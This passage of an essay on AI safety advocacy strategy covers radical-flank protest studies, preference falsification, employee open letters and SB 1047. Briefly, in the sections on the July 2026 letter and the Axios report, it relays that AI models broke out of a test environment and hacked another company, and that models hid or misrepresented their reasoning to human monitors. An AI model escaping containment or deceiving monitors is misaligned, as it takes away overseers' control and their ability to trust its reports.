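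The first experiment, with 1,116 participants, was about animal rights. The radical demand was to end all human consumption of animals, and the radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing meat lorries with blood. The second experiment, with 1,656 participants, was about climate change. The first group in that experiment wanted to end fossil fuel use either within a year or, for cars and heating, over 15 years. Its members either held peaceful marches or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

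Radical tactics helped the moderate group slightly. Its average support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100 in the climate experiment. Radical demands had no reliable effect on support for the moderate group in either. These are the averages from the climate experiment:

| First group's demands | Peaceful tactics | Radical tactics |
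|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| Radical | 70.2 | 72.8 |

An AI group that openly asks for a ban on superintelligence but breaks no laws most resembles the group with radical demands and peaceful tactics. Support for the moderates was 1.8 points out of 100 higher with that group than with one whose demands and tactics were both moderate, a difference that could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, the radical demands are unlikely to have lowered support for the moderates by more than about 2 points. This is mildly reassuring for blunt groups that worry about harming others, but disappointing for those that hope to make the moderates look good.

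However, bluntness reduced support for the group itself. In the animal experiment, support for the first group averaged 4.46 when its demands were moderate and 2.53 when they were radical. The drop from radical tactics was only about half as large.

Simpson and colleagues point out that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast more likely. The moderate group in their study also had no opponents trying to link it to the radicals. Their participants were members of the public, whereas Tyre's example involved congressional staff, who remember people who waste their time.

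Social Change Lab, a British research group, looked for the effect outside the laboratory in a study that Ostarek and colleagues published in 2024. The group had YouGov survey the same people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Of the 1,741 people in the first survey, 1,415 answered the second. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and it tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

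Support for climate policies rose too, but not among those people in particular. The researchers attributed that rise mainly to news coverage of the COP27 climate summit, held at the same time. They also saw signs of polarisation, with people who were already unsympathetic tending to become more so. The survey didn't assign anyone to hear about the protests, so it can't rule out other explanations. One reader suggested that some people might claim both to know Just Stop Oil and to support Friends of the Earth because they like to appear well informed about the environment.

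Other results are less favourable. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment in which extreme protests reduced support for the protesting group, willingness to join the movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax, and did not benefit a more moderate group. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK, in which disruption turned people against the activists but not against the wider movement.

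The newest study, *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026), helps explain the disagreement. It used a language model to rate the attitudes of 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments towards Fridays for Future, a moderate climate group. It then compared the effect of recent coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, with that of coverage of Fridays for Future itself.

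On left-leaning news sites, every ten extra articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days raised the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future by 7 percent. On right-leaning sites, they lowered the odds by 5 percent. Mayrhofer and colleagues found no lasting benefit, and over the long run support among left-leaning commenters grew more slowly after coverage of Last Generation than after coverage of Fridays for Future.

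Opponents can also tie moderates to radicals on purpose. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) recounts that a Conservative minister called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". The paper finds no sign that the group turned the public against climate policy, but describes the group's effect on the wider movement as uncertain. Just Stop Oil's stunts also communicated its policy ask poorly. In the paper's survey of 250 people, 83 percent had heard of the group, but only 17 people could roughly state its demand, an end to new oil and gas licences.

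No study seems to have tested how a radical flank affects other groups in AI advocacy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) comes closest. It tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This suggests that a group that talks mainly about extinction may find it harder to recruit supporters, but the study did not measure the effect on other groups.

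These studies give an AI group little reason to keep quiet to protect its allies' public image. They give it a better reason to avoid disruption, which sometimes helps moderate groups but may also harden opponents. They don't settle whether frank talk of extinction causes other groups to lose meetings with officials.

### Dividing the work

Some advocates would prefer groups to specialise. Insiders would negotiate over what is achievable now, while outsiders would say what is ultimately needed and add pressure. Animal campaigners already work like this. The Humane League has run social media campaigns against the meat company Tyson Foods, while the Good Food Institute celebrated Tyson's investment in a start-up that makes meat without slaughter.

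An Open Philanthropy employee, writing in a personal capacity, saw a similar pattern in European Union AI policy. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, started a public conversation. In the employee's view, this gave policymakers context that made their talks with a quieter group, The Future Society, more productive. This is only one person's impression, but it comes from someone who had doubts about calling for a pause.

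In the ten-group example, every group that moderates does more harm than good, so there is no case for dividing the work between insiders who moderate and outsiders who don't. But officials have time for only a few groups, so the first insiders may be worth much more than later ones. Suppose the first three groups to moderate gain 12 points each, any others gain 3, and the costs stay the same. The best total is then plus 9, with three insiders and seven outsiders. Each insider finishes at plus 10 and each outsider at minus 3, so the outsiders have to care about the total, and someone has to be willing to fund them. That funding is far from assured when so little AI safety money goes to advocacy.

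The arrangement fails if the insiders disparage the outsiders. Suppose each insider tells officials that the outsiders are unreasonable, and so lowers each outsider's score by 3 points instead of 1. The total falls from plus 9 to minus 33, although the insiders' scores haven't changed.

Insiders have a motive to distance themselves openly from radicals, because Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to gain even more from the contrast if they do. But the moderate group in their experiments gained without saying anything about the radical group, and it gained from that group's tactics, not its demands. An insider can therefore condemn threats or blocked roads without dismissing a halt to AI development as absurd. Someone who sincerely thinks a halt would be harmful should still say so and explain why. An insider who privately favours a halt does much more damage by calling it extreme, because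 officials will take the remark as expert opinion.

In a later argument about PauseAI, one commenter thought people could call a pause the best solution and admit that it wasn't politically viable without losing much. Instead, the commenter said, they dismissed the idea even in theory, which narrowed the Overton window for other proposals. Another commenter replied that opponents would quote any support for a pause as a plan to destroy America's technological lead, and pointed to SB 1047, a failed California safety bill whose opponents, in this commenter's view, had lied about it freely. That risk is real, but an insider can avoid it by declining to endorse a pause, without attacking the people who do.

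Outsiders can also undermine insiders. The Open Philanthropy employee agreed that RSPs are insufficient and thought ControlAI should have campaigned on that message. ControlAI instead called them counterproductive "safety-washing", which the employee feared could put companies off adopting one at all. If an outside group calls an RSP a useful step but nowhere near enough, insiders can still ask for the next step.

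## Why shared views stay private, and what joint statements do

An insider who privately favours halting AI development may keep quiet because no colleagues seem to agree. If those colleagues are keeping quiet for the same reason, they all underestimate how many others share their view, and will continue to do so until some of them speak up.

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for misrepresenting one's preferences in public because of perceived social pressure. It can go further than self-censorship, since a person may praise a policy they dislike instead of just keeping quiet about it. Kuran used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone in Eastern Europe, including the people who took part. People had hidden their dislike of their governments, which made those governments look invincible and misled even the people themselves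 about the chances of an uprising. Once enough of them lost their fear, opposition could grow very quickly.

The central mistake is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group hold a view while believing that most of the others reject it. They lack common knowledge, meaning a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. If fifty researchers each told the same friend in confidence that they want a ban on superintelligence, the friend would know that fifty people want one, but each researcher would still know only of their own support.

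### Ten people with thresholds

Sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains how silence like this can break or persist. It defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

Suppose ten researchers all privately want a ban, and their thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 speaks without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 then sees one speaker and joins in. That makes two, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

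If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, the first person still speaks, but everyone else now needs at least two speakers and sees only one, so nobody follows. The average threshold rises from 4.5 to 4.6, and the number of speakers falls from ten to one. An official visiting both groups would conclude that the first was unanimous and that the second had one member with an eccentric view, although all twenty people want the same thing.

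Slee (2012) criticizes the use of cascade models to explain the Arab Spring. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* argues that very small differences in thresholds can produce very different results. Nobody can see these thresholds in advance. A silent room might hold ten secret supporters of a ban or none, and the model is compatible with both. Anyone who uses it to argue that a hidden majority exists needs separate evidence of what people privately think.

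### "I sign if N others do"

In the stalled group, two people now have a threshold of 2, and each would speak if the other did. If they promised each other to speak, they and the first speaker would make three, which would bring in the person with a threshold of 3 and then everyone else.

A conditional pledge has the same effect without requiring them to find each other. Each person privately tells an organiser, "I will sign if at least N others do." The organiser then publishes the names of the largest group in which everyone's condition is met. A group of k people is possible if at least k of those who pledged have thresholds of k − 1 or lower. In the stalled group, k can be 10 because the most demanding person requires only nine others. If the conditions can't be met, the organiser publishes nothing and nobody is exposed.

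Pledges don't remove real disagreement, and that disagreement can also hide some of the agreement. Suppose the person with threshold 5 opposes a ban and will never sign. Then at most five people will sign. Four more people want a ban, but each needs at least six others to sign, and too few will. People also have to trust the organiser with their names, and many care more about who else signs than about how many do.

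### Employees of AI companies

In September 2025, two supporters of a ban on AGI published an appeal to employees who had joined AI companies to make the technology safer but privately thought the race was unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban. They wanted these employees to say so publicly, in words outsiders would understand, but did not ask them to resign. An employee could describe an international ban as plan A and their own job as plan B, in case plan A never happened. They compared this to nuclear arms control, where the United States did not reduce its arsenal unilaterally but made clear that it would accept a deal.

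They argued that silence prevents the common knowledge people need to coordinate on plan A. They also thought that working at a company gradually changes people's views, and that silent idealists provide cover for colleagues who are there for the salary or the status. They urged everyone else to praise employees who spoke out and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who joined and said nothing.

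One of the two writers had often had much the same conversation with friends at the companies. The friends would say that their colleagues would react badly, and perhaps that speaking out could cost them their jobs. The writer would answer that it was more loyal to ask for a rule binding every company than to ask their employer to accept a burden alone. The friends would accept the logic but still refuse, because "the vibes are all wrong".

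Several employees responded to the appeal by stating their views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to stop it killing everyone seemed really bad, and that he wished people could coordinate not to. Someone who works on making Anthropic's models more capable said that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement on the present course. This person regularly said such things inside the company and had not suffered much for it, but wouldn't expect the same elsewhere.

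Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, refused to do what the appeal asked because he thought a ban, though it might be nice in theory, was nowhere near politically feasible and would probably be badly implemented. He also did not believe alignment was so hard that every plan within the current approach was doomed. He thought speaking out would either go unnoticed or annoy senior people and make them see safety researchers as troublemakers, which would reduce his influence over how the company builds AI. He recommended arguing the case in internal memos and chat channels instead.

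Nanda expected that an employee who made inflammatory remarks on podcasts would stop getting company permission to appear on them, and that appearing after being refused might be a firing offence. He said listeners should assume that anyone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind, and admitted that people who took his own interviews as a complete account of his views might draw some wrong conclusions.

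Nate Soares of MIRI replied that most listeners don't make this allowance. They hear cheerful researchers discussing technical ideas and conclude that the researchers have things under control. He suggested that researchers could mention in passing, in a friendly tone, that they think the situation is crazy and that stopping would be better. He thought a researcher who lost permission to give interviews for saying so should probably leave the company and say why.

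Others disagreed with a ban. One OpenAI employee opposed both a ban and a pause but thought it important that Gao could speak freely. Another thought a ban would deprive people of AI's benefits and let computing power accumulate for use once it ended, though this person would gladly support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. A researcher who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause now considered it premature. This researcher feared that asking too early would use up political will that would be more valuable later, when the evidence was stronger and AI systems could help with the research.

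Fear is one of at least two things that keep employees quiet. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind recalled "a vague miasma of fear" about talking publicly, and in hindsight often couldn't identify anything worth being afraid of. A threshold model describes this kind of silence, and a pledge might end it. Nanda, however, doesn't call for a ban because he doesn't think doing so would help, and he presumably wouldn't start even if fifty colleagues did.

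This makes the advice to distrust silent employees risky. Outsiders can't tell an employee who supports a ban but is afraid to say so from one who sincerely opposes it, and pressuring both could make the opponent fake support. One critic of the appeal predicted this would happen if the norm caught on. A supporter of speaking out agreed that it would be bad but thought the field was far from having that problem.

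### Researchers who agreed but would not sign

The same two writers also circulated a short statement in favour of banning superintelligence, mainly to technical safety researchers outside the leading companies. Some researchers agreed with it but declined to sign. The writers published a list of fourteen reasons for not signing, with answers. The list is useful evidence of why people keep shared views private, because it covers researchers who already agreed with the statement.

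Only about three of the reasons concern how others would react. Some people did not want to put themselves forward, so the writers offered them a conditional pledge. Others thought the safety community had limited political capital or should save it until after a catastrophe. The writers replied that a crisis is useful only to people who have prepared for it, and that they still found the 2023 statement on extinction useful in conversations two years later.

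About six of the reasons concern wording. People objected that a term was ambiguous, that they would have put it differently, or that the text left out the danger they cared about most. Some would not support a "permanent" ban, although the statement did not contain the word. Its writers said they wanted a ban about as hard to overturn as those on human cloning or on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They also conceded that researchers who agreed with the core of the statement had a good reason not to sign if it misdescribed their views.

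Fear therefore seems to be a smaller obstacle among these researchers than one would expect from a threshold model, though the list does not show how often people gave each reason. Someone who is embarrassed to sign can also easily tell an organiser that they object to a minor detail, such as a comma. One reader thought the writers should have asked researchers what they would be willing to sign before drafting the text, as scientific bodies do with their position statements.

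### Three public statements

Three widely signed statements show what happens to the list of names when the request changes.

| Statement | Danger named | Request | Heads of leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Extinction | Treat the risk as a global priority | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed |
| October 2025 | Several, including extinction | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | No head of a leading US company signed |
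| July 2026 | Progress beyond human understanding or control | Develop tools for pacing AI development | Amodei signed, and OpenAI endorsed it |

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously. The statement doesn't call for any particular law, so the head of an AI company could sign it and continue developing AI.

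A stated aim of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* was also to create common knowledge, in this case of opposition to "a rush to superintelligence". It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support. The signatories included five Nobel laureates and prominent figures from the American left and right. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. One version of the institute's page shows 71,390 signatures.

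Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said he had personally invited the heads of all the leading US AI companies to sign and that none did. He thought the 2023 statement had attracted both people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race at all, and that the new statement separated them. A few researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did sign, according to the institute.

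But Tegmark also reported that someone at one of the top companies had told him he would sign if he didn't fear the effect on his career. Tegmark invited employees in the same position to email him a conditional pledge, stating how many colleagues would have to sign with them. The report is second-hand and concerns one person, and Tegmark was collecting signatures at the time. Still, it shows that the list of signatories can't be assumed to include everyone who agreed.

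The third statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. By the next day, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed it. They warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the US government to back work across countries on the technical methods and institutions that would let people control the speed of AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026) that "they don't want a pause" in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

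In the argument over the September appeal, Nanda said he would be pretty shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of employees would publicly ask for everyone to be shut down, themselves included. The July letter doesn't prove him wrong, because its signatories asked for much less. Nanda signed it too, and said that having the option to change pace was "obviously good".

Signing was also much safer than it would have been in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Encode, one of the nonprofits OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

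Even so, many signatories withheld their names. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list that the user akrolsmir (2026) saved on launch day, has 1,134 entries, of which 267 (24 percent) are anonymous. Some of the anonymous signatories may just value their privacy, or may have feared angry strangers more than their managers. But if almost a quarter of those willing to sign a mild letter with their employers' approval preferred not to be named, a demand for a halt would presumably deter many more.

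The great majority of employees did not sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduced a rough count based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. It found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. These companies employ salespeople and recruiters as well as researchers, and some staff may never have seen the letter, so those who didn't sign can't be assumed to oppose it.

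### What employees told Axios

Four months later, employees were expressing stronger fears anonymously. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many people at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning from human monitors or misrepresented it to them.

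Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others said the companies should stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to allow more time for security work. Neither company endorsed a halt to training in these replies.

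The report is good evidence that some employees want to go further than the July letter, but it is little help in estimating how many. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 16,000 staff, according to LinkedIn figures, and two dozen sources could represent a large or small faction of them. People who are alarmed are also more likely to talk to a reporter.

Not all of this silence is self-censorship, since employees presumably have to keep the test results of unreleased models confidential. But that duty would not stop them from saying they want training to stop, and some of their superiors had already been fairly blunt in public. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The clearest gap is between employees who say anonymously that they want training to stop and colleagues who will publicly ask only for the means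 to slow it.

### What vague wording buys

Each statement was vague about something different. The 2023 statement was clear about the danger but not about what governments should do. A policymaker told one of the two writers behind the proposed ban that he or she couldn't tell from the statement whether experts wanted international cooperation. The statement could be read as a request for more money for the experts' own research.

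The signatories of the October 2025 statement were clear about what they wanted to prohibit but not about how to enforce it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the statement counterproductive and silly, as Mowshowitz recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball argued that any workable version would be much less pleasant to sign, because it would need a global body with dangerous amounts of power. The writer Scott Alexander defended vague statements as a way to establish that people care before they work out specific plans. Tegmark added that campaigners were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and Ball replied that such a ban is far easier to implement.

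Ball joined OpenAI and signed the July 2026 letter. He explained that he still did not know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. This is consistent with his earlier objection to demanding a prohibition without a mechanism, because the new letter asked governments to help build a mechanism and did not demand that anyone use it.

The July signatories were fairly specific about their request but vague about the danger. Soares went through the text clause by clause and called it "a far cry from real candor", though also a good step. He was harshest about the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he thought presented AI as a good thing that needs only a little extra care. He also found "emerging risks" ambiguous. He suspected readers would think of models breaking out of test environments, while signatories would mean machines that replicate,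 improve themselves and eventually crush humanity. He would have preferred a statement that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

Mowshowitz liked Soares's sentence better but defended the published one. He thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because many people would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it. In his view, the organisers had said about as much as they could while keeping so many important names.

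He is probably right about the names, since people with opposite hopes signed. Vie McCoy of OpenAI wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping", and looked forward to a galaxy shared with many superintelligences. Gao wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. An official can safely conclude from the letter that more than a thousand insiders think the world may need a way to slow AI and doesn't have one. That is valuable to know, and a blunter letter with 50 names would have been weaker evidence for it. The official can't conclude that the signatories want a slowdown now, or that they expect extinction without one.

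The organisers let signatories add personal comments, so people could be more candid without driving other signatories away. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, wrote in hers that building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them is "an insane and suicidal thing to do". But only 70 of the 1,134 launch-day signatories left a public comment, and few officials will read even those. The next letter's organisers could ask every signatory the same two questions, such as how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they would support a slowdown today, and publish the totals without names.

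## Whether asking for less wins more

A mild letter attracts more signatures than a blunt one. Many defenders of moderation believe that mild requests also win more from governments. Whether they are right depends on how legislators react, and three simple models of how they react support conflicting strategies.

### Three models of a request

Suppose every possible AI law has a strictness from 0 (no new rules) to 10 (a full ban on superintelligence). Current law is at 0.

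In one model, a request is put to a yes-or-no vote. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, used it to study how American communities set their school budgets. An official proposes a budget, and if the voters reject it, they get a fixed fallback. Because voters can choose only between the two, the official can win more money than most of them would ideally spend.

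Suppose one legislator decides whether an AI law passes. Her ideal strictness is 2, and she dislikes a law that is too strict as much as one that is equally too weak. If no law counts as 0, a law at 4 is no worse for her than no law, so she accepts anything up to 4. A group that asks for 8 gets 0, one that asks for 4 gets 4, and one that asks for 2 gets only 2. In this model, a group does best by asking for the strictest law that will pass, which may be much stricter than the legislator would like.

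In practice the group has to guess her limit. If her ideal is equally likely to be 1 or 3, her limit is either 2 or 6. Asking for 2 is certain to succeed, while asking for 6 succeeds half the time and yields 3 on average. The group should ask for 2 if it thinks any rules are far better than none, and for 6 if it thinks nothing less would prevent extinction.

In another model, the legislator splits the difference between the group and an industry opponent who wants no new rules. A group that asks for 8 gets 4, and a group that asks for 4 gets 2. This rewards exaggeration, but the opponent can exaggerate too. If the opponent demands the repeal of existing rules, which might count as −4, a group that asks for 8 gets only 2. A legislator who expects everyone to inflate their requests may also start discounting them.

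In the remaining model, signalling, the legislator treats the request as evidence about the danger. Suppose she starts with a 50 percent belief that the danger is severe, and that groups make mild requests 20 percent of the time when the danger is severe and 90 percent of the time when it is mild. Out of 100 groups, 50 face a severe danger and 10 of those ask mildly, while 45 of the other 50 do. Only 10 of the 55 mild requests come from groups facing a severe danger, so a mild request lowers her belief to about 18 percent. A strong request raises it to 89 percent.

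| Model | Ask for 8 | Ask for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no vote | Law at 0 | Law at 4 |
| Splitting the difference | Law at 4 | Law at 2 |
| Signalling | Belief in severe danger rises to 89% | Belief in severe danger falls to 18% |

A mild request does less to suggest that the danger is small if caution is common and legislators know it. If groups facing a severe danger asked mildly 80 percent of the time, a mild request would lower a legislator's belief that the danger is severe only to 47 percent. A group can also prevent the inference by stating its fear along with its request.

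Most bills go through more than one of these processes. Suppose a committee compromises by halving the request, and the legislator then votes on the result. A request for 4 becomes a law at 2, and a request for 8 becomes a law at 4, but a request for 10 becomes a bill at 5, which fails. The group does best by asking for more than it expects to get, but not for as much as possible.

The request might also change what the legislator wants. Suppose her ideal strictness is four times her belief in severe danger, so it starts at 2. If a mild request cuts her belief to 18 percent, her ideal falls to about 0.7 and her limit to about 1.5, so she now rejects a law at 4. If a strong request raises her belief to 89 percent, her limit rises to about 7. These figures overstate the advantage of a strong request, since a real legislator hears from many other people and one request would rarely change her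 belief so much.

A group can try to persuade her without asking for more. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) found that being able to provide information before the vote strictly benefits the proposer when the two sides' expected interests are far enough apart. In the example here, raising her ideal by 1 point raises her limit by 2. So even a group with a modest request has a reason to be candid about the danger, unless the warning itself would put her off.

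### Anchoring and the door in the face

Two findings from psychology seem to support asking for a lot. The first is anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later judgements towards it. This finding has held up unusually well. In the Many Labs project, published in 2014, more than 6,000 people in 36 samples answered questions such as how high Mount Everest is, after seeing a number that was much too high or too low. The anchor had a strong effect on all four questions.

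But someone guessing the height of Everest has no stake in the answer and hears only one suggestion, while a legislator also hears from the industry. Most requests about AI are also not numbers. Anchoring might affect the size of a fine, or how much computing power a developer must use before a rule applies, but it is much less likely to decide whether developers need a licence.

In bargaining experiments, an ambitious first offer often moves the settlement closer to it. But the participants usually need a deal, while a legislator can turn an AI group away and lose little. Martin Schweinsberg and colleagues reported in 2012 that extreme first offers can also offend people and make some of them walk away.

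The door-in-the-face technique is to make a large request, accept a refusal, and then make the smaller request one wanted all along. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested it on American students in 1975. They asked some students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for a day, and 17 percent agreed. They asked others to spend two hours a week counselling young offenders for at least two years. After these students refused, 50 percent agreed to the zoo trip.

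Cialdini proposed that the technique works because people feel obliged to answer a concession with one of their own. A German team repeated the experiment with about 400 people and reported in 2021 that the technique still worked. Reviews of the studies in between usually find a small average effect. They also find that the technique is more reliable for getting people to agree to a request than for getting them to carry it out.

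The technique works best when the same person makes both requests, one straight after the other, for the same good cause. In one of Cialdini's experiments, the advantage disappeared when a different person made the second request. The technique therefore gives no reason to expect that one group's call for a ban will make an official feel obliged to grant another group's request for audits. The radical flank studies discussed earlier test that idea more directly. A senator who turns down a ban in March may also no longer feel obliged to grant a smaller request by September, after hearing from staff, constituents and lobbyists.

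### Levin's case for small wins

Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, argued in 2024 that AI advocates rely too much on the Overton window. He wrote that the image makes it hard to imagine a proposal backfiring, because people don't accidentally close a window while trying to open it. He thought advocates should pay more attention to the ratchet effect, in which small gains are hard to reverse and make the next gain easier.

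In his experience, the more effective people in Washington look for measures that are good in themselves and also "shrink the size of the ask" for the policy they ultimately want. They do this more than they push for an ideal and then make concessions. His example was the farm lobby, which quietly befriends everyone and keeps receiving tens of billions of dollars a year in subsidies.

Levin's main AI example was the reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The rule put a government office in charge of collecting information about advanced models. Officials could later expand that office instead of creating a new one, its staff would learn how to handle the information, and people would come to think it natural for the government to have it. Levin doubted that any of this would have happened if advocates had worked only on ideal policies.

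He made an exception for very short deadlines. If there is no time to build on small wins, a group may as well take a 2 percent chance at a policy that would work. But even with only five years left, he thought it better to win something in 2024 and something more in 2026 than to hold out for everything. He also said he knew of little systematic evidence on either side, and that an ideal movement might use both approaches.

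A reader with long experience in Washington disagreed, writing that Congress now passes few bills and that those it does pass tend to be either very large reforms or huge packages that legislators feel they must approve. The reader couldn't think of anyone influential who was pursuing small wins. The objection is only partial, because the reader also said that many small proposals get into the packages.

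Another reader had asked 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings. They complained about people who wasted their time or didn't understand why something couldn't happen, but none complained about radical ideas. Levin replied that radical requests are harder to explain and usually need more complicated procedures, so an advocate has to be better prepared to make them.

Romer and Rosenthal's model poses a different problem for Levin. In it, when the fallback is below what the median voter wants, raising it lowers the most a proposer can win next. In the AI example, if a group first wins a law at 1, the legislator, whose ideal is still 2, now accepts at most 3, because a law at 3 is as far from her ideal as the law she already has. If the group first wins a law at 2, she won't accept anything stricter. A small win makes a bigger one easier only if it raises her ideal by more than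 half the win's size.

Oregon's school budget votes provide some evidence that a large request is easier to reject when the fallback is better. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected a budget often fell back to little or no local funding. From 1987 to 1990, it could at least keep the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets. Likewise, legislators may find it easier to reject AI licensing once an AI reporting law is in place.

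Levin's mechanisms could still outweigh this effect. If an incident-reporting law reveals alarming incidents, legislators may want much stricter rules. But a small win has to last long enough to change their minds, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. Levin's argument is stronger for statutes, which a new president can't repeal alone.

### The fight over SB 1047

Advocates of modest requests had their biggest test in California in 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced a bill called SB 1047, sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, Encode and a progressive economic group. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, which no small company could afford. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the final version required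 developers to:

- protect their models from theft, and be able to shut them down
- write, follow and publish a safety plan, with sensitive parts removed
- test whether a model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure
- keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm
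- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents

The bill also protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. Its findings mentioned weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but not extinction or an AI takeover.

Some early amendments made SB 1047 stronger. In 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding third-party audits and removing an exemption from some of the bill's duties. But in August Wiener made large concessions. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The bill would no longer create a regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. They would face civil penalties only if a violation caused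 harm or an imminent threat. Wiener also dropped the penalty of perjury for false safety certifications.

Opponents had emphasized that penalty. Some claimed the bill would give the new regulator "police powers", and the start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that perjury means wilfully stating something known to be false. Wiener removed the penalty anyway, but the campaign against the bill continued.

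Opponents of SB 1047 included OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi. Elon Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic came to view it favourably after the amendments. The Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. In a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on, Californians favoured it by 62 percent to 25, according to *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on anonymous supporters' accounts.

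California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on more evidence.

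Newsom's reasons are in tension, since he called the bill both too narrow and too strict. In their account, the bill's supporters dismiss his letter as insincere and guess that wealthy investors who had helped him politically had more influence. They may be right, but they were on the losing side and their sources are anonymous.

### What the veto showed

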